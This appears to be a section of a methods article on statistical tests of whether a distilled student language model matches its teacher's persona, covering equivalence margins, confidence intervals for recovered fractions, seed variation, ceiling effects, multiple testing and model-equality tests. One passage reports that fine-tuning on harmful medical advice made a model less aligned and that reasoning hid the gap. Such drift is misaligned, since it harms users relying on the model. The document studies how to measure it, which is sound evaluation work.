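A team that calculated only the unpaired interval, −1 to 11, could truthfully report no significant difference between teacher and student. It could not conclude that they match, because the interval includes a gap of ten points. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that small enough samples will nearly always produce a non-significant result, so a team could make its student pass this test by asking fewer questions.

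An equivalence test requires evidence that the student matches the teacher. Before seeing any scores, the team chooses a margin, the largest gap it would consider unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the student falls short of the teacher by the margin or more, and one to rule out that it exceeds the teacher by that much. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

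Combining this with the usual test for a difference gives four possible results, shown here for a margin of five points:

| Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 | Match |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Real gap, but small enough to count as a match |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 to 7.6 | 1.9 to 8.1 | Real gap, no match shown |
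| 5 | 3.05 | 0.0 to 10.0 | −1.0 to 11.0 | Neither a gap nor a match shown |

The result in the second row can happen in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in Korean and English, with an equivalence margin of ten percentage points. Four models showed a detectable difference of at most 4.8 points between the languages, but all 12 passed the equivalence test.

### Justifying the margin

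Developers often claim equivalence without choosing a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the scores can choose it to get the conclusion they want. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of model designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in training loss, and all ten were at 0.03.

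Running the same teacher twice shows how small a margin the test can use. In the invented example, the gap between two runs would have a standard error of 0.92, so the margin would have to be nearly three points for a perfect copy to have an 80% chance of passing. Kaplan (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on 220 prompts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. On a seven-point quality scale, the runs differed by 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. The margin, fixed beforehand, was 0.3 points. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight passed, but one compressed to 3 bits did not. Kaplan expects the procedure to work for distillation too.

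However, a team shouldn't base the margin only on the difference between two runs. That difference shrinks as the team adds questions, so it reflects how small a gap the test can detect, not how large a gap matters to users. If the team set the margin equal to that difference, a smaller, noisier test would have a more lenient margin.

Basing the margin on the standard deviation has a similar flaw, because a less consistent judge would increase the standard deviation and so widen the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations. A better reason, which the paper also gives, is that human raters typically disagree by more than three points.

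For a persona, a team could base the margin on a change it already accepts. If it would be equally happy to deploy the teacher at a steering strength of 1.9 or 2, the difference in trait score between those two strengths is a reasonable margin. The margin could also come from harmless rewordings of the questions. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) builds a test that ignores differences no larger than those rewordings cause. Each behaviour needs its own margin, since a five-point difference in cheerfulness may not matter, but five extra harmful answers per hundred probably would.

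The margin determines how many questions the test needs. If a perfect copy is to pass 80% of the time, Lakens's formula gives approximately

number of questions = 8.6 × (standard deviation of the paired differences / margin)²

In the example, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 7, so a margin of five points needs about 20 questions and a margin of two needs about 110. A student with a small real gap would need more questions to pass.

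Capability tests need many more questions because each answer is either right or wrong. In Singh's data, compressing a model typically changed whether its answer was correct on 14% of MMLU questions, though many of these changes cancelled out in the total score. Singh calculates that a test with a margin of two percentage points needs 2,164 questions to give a perfect copy an 80% chance of passing. But the calculation overlooks that a perfect copy can fail by scoring either too high or too low, so its real chance would be about 60%. Lakens's formula gives about 3,000 questions for an 80% chance.

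### The uncertainty of a recovered fraction

The highest recovered fraction that König and colleagues report, 0.61, came from changes of 54 percentage points in the student and 88 in the teacher. With 100 requests per model, the standard errors of these changes are 5.4 and 3.3 points. The delta method, which treats the fraction as roughly linear near its measured value, combines them:

standard error ≈ 0.61 × √[(5.4/54)² + (3.3/88)²] ≈ 0.07

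The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.74. This calculation assumes four independent samples, although all the models answered the same requests. A paired calculation would be better, but it needs the label for every answer.

The delta method fails when the teacher's effect is close to zero and the fraction becomes unstable. Fieller's method handles this by testing every possible fraction ρ. If ρ is the true value, the student's change minus ρ times the teacher's change should be zero apart from noise. The method keeps every ρ for which

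|student's change − ρ × teacher's change| ≤ 1.96 × √(Vₛ + ρ²Vₜ)

where Vₛ and Vₜ are the squared standard errors of the two changes. The table applies both methods to Qwen2.5, using the published rates and again assuming independent samples.

| Steering strength | Teacher's change | Student's change | Recovered fraction | Delta interval | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 point | 1 point | 1.00 | −7.9 to 9.9 | Every number |
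| −0.10 | 19 points | 6 points | 0.32 | −0.13 to 0.76 | −0.10 to 0.92 |
| −0.25 | 88 points | 54 points | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.75 |

At the weakest steering, the data are compatible even with the student changing ten times as much as the teacher. The student's change minus ten times the teacher's is −9 points, with a standard error of about 30 points. At −0.10, the student may have recovered almost none of the effect or almost all of it, so the fraction measured there is poor evidence about how transfer changes with steering strength.

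*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that Fieller's interval is bounded only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. An unbounded interval is the correct result when the data barely constrain the fraction. Methods that always give finite limits can miss the true value far more often than their stated confidence level implies. Calculating many fractions and publishing only those with finite intervals also makes the stated confidence unreliable. Before training any student, it is better to choose traits that the teacher clearly shows.

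An equivalence test also works for fractions. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes how drug regulators accept a copy of a medicine if the 90% interval for a ratio of drug levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The 90% interval for König and colleagues' student is about 0.50 to 0.72, so it would clearly fail. There is no particular reason to use these limits for personas, but a student whose whole interval lies below 0.8 has a real gap.

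### Training seeds

None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. That variation matters for any claim about a training method, such as that rank 32 copies a persona better than rank 8, but not for a team that will deploy the exact student it tested.

Suppose students trained with different seeds have scores with a standard deviation of three points. With five students, the 95% interval for the method's average is ±3.7 points, even with no measurement error in each student's score. With three students, it is ±7.5 points, partly because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread. Each student should learn from newly generated teacher answers, since Nief and colleagues found that the data seed mattered more than the training seed. The control student also needs several runs.

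How much the random seed matters depends on the measurement. In Kaplan's drift experiments, two models trained on the same harmful advice with different seeds became less aligned by 12.1 and 12.4 points. But measurements of the models' activations differed between seeds by up to about 20% of the full effect, compared with 1% to 3% when the test prompts changed. When Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, changing only the random sample of text used for compression changed which method did better in five of eight tests.

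### Scores near 100

An equivalence test is easiest to pass at the top of the scale, where passing means least. A teacher might score 97 at strengths of both 2 and 3 because the judge can't score it much higher. A student with a much weaker persona could also score 97 and pass. Its scores would vary little, so the interval would be narrow and the result would look reliable.

Kaplan found that reasoning hid a difference between two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering. One was trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful, and the other, a control, only on correct advice. With reasoning on, nearly all the control's answers received the top score, and the two versions were within three points of each other on a test of self-interested behaviour. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers was 30 points lower for the version trained on harmful advice than for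 the control. Reasoning had moved both versions towards the top of the scale, though Kaplan argues that this explains only part of the hidden difference.

A persona test therefore needs some questions on which the teacher scores between about 30 and 80. Testing at several reasoning settings and having people compare answers side by side can help too. Scores near 100 are also heavily skewed, so the usual confidence intervals are less accurate. A team can instead resample whole questions thousands of times and see how much the gap varies, as Kaplan did.

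### Many off-target tests

Testing many off-target behaviours will produce false alarms. If a team tests 67, the number Ong and colleagues measured, even a perfect copy will differ significantly from its teacher on about three of them at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 67 tests would need a p-value below 0.00075. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and finds at least as many real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/67, the next with 0.05/66 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three differences are significant. Under Bonferroni, only the first would be.

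Both corrections make real gaps harder to detect, which is a bad trade-off in a safety test. A team can instead name a few critical behaviours in advance, such as compliance with harmful requests, and test them separately with many prompts. It can use the rest of the panel to look for possible problems, then retest anything suspicious on new prompts.

With equivalence tests, a team claiming that the student matches on every behaviour doesn't need a correction for multiple testing, because the claim fails if any one test fails. But even a perfect copy then has to pass all 67 tests. If the tests are independent, an 80% chance of passing them all requires about two and a half times as many questions per behaviour as an 80% chance of passing one. A team that lists whichever behaviours passed does need a correction, and *NOLLI* applied Holm's method to its 12 equivalence tests.

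### Comparing the text itself

All these tests require someone to choose what to score. A two-sample test compares the models' outputs directly and can detect differences nobody thought to measure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check whether companies that host open models are running the original version.

Their best test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Suppose two teacher answers agree at six positions on average, two student answers also agree at six, and a teacher answer agrees with a student answer at four. The distance between the models is

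6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4

The distance between identical models would be close to zero. To find out whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the test shuffles the labels that show which model wrote each answer, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If few shuffles give a distance that large, the models probably differ.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training text was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. So it would probably flag most distilled students, including good ones. The test counts matches position by position, so one extra word at the start of an answer can misalign everything after it.

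A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. Across versions of Llama models, the distance explained only 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed. A negative result doesn't prove that the models match, either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test rarely detected a mild form of compression in smaller models, and that differences in serving software could cause false positives. A team using this test should therefore run the steered teacher and its student with the same serving software.

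Newer tests use the models' probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the model under test and about 100 from the reference model, ranks them by the reference model's probabilities, and checks whether the single answer's rank is consistent with chance. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitors the probabilities of single tokens, which is cheap enough to repeat every hour. This method could catch a later change to a deployed student, but not a persona that fades halfway through an answer.

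No student matches its teacher exactly, so with enough data, any ordinary two-sample test will detect a difference, even if the student is very good. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) instead test whether the distance between two distributions is smaller than a chosen margin. Their version based on a normal approximation can give too many false matches when the margin is small. Their resampling version controls this error better but needs more data to confirm a match.

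The distance has no natural unit, so its margin is hard to justify. Liu and Gandy suggest setting it at the smallest distance the test can reliably detect, but then a smaller sample makes the margin more lenient. A persona team could instead set the margin at the distance between the teacher at two steering strengths the team considers interchangeable.
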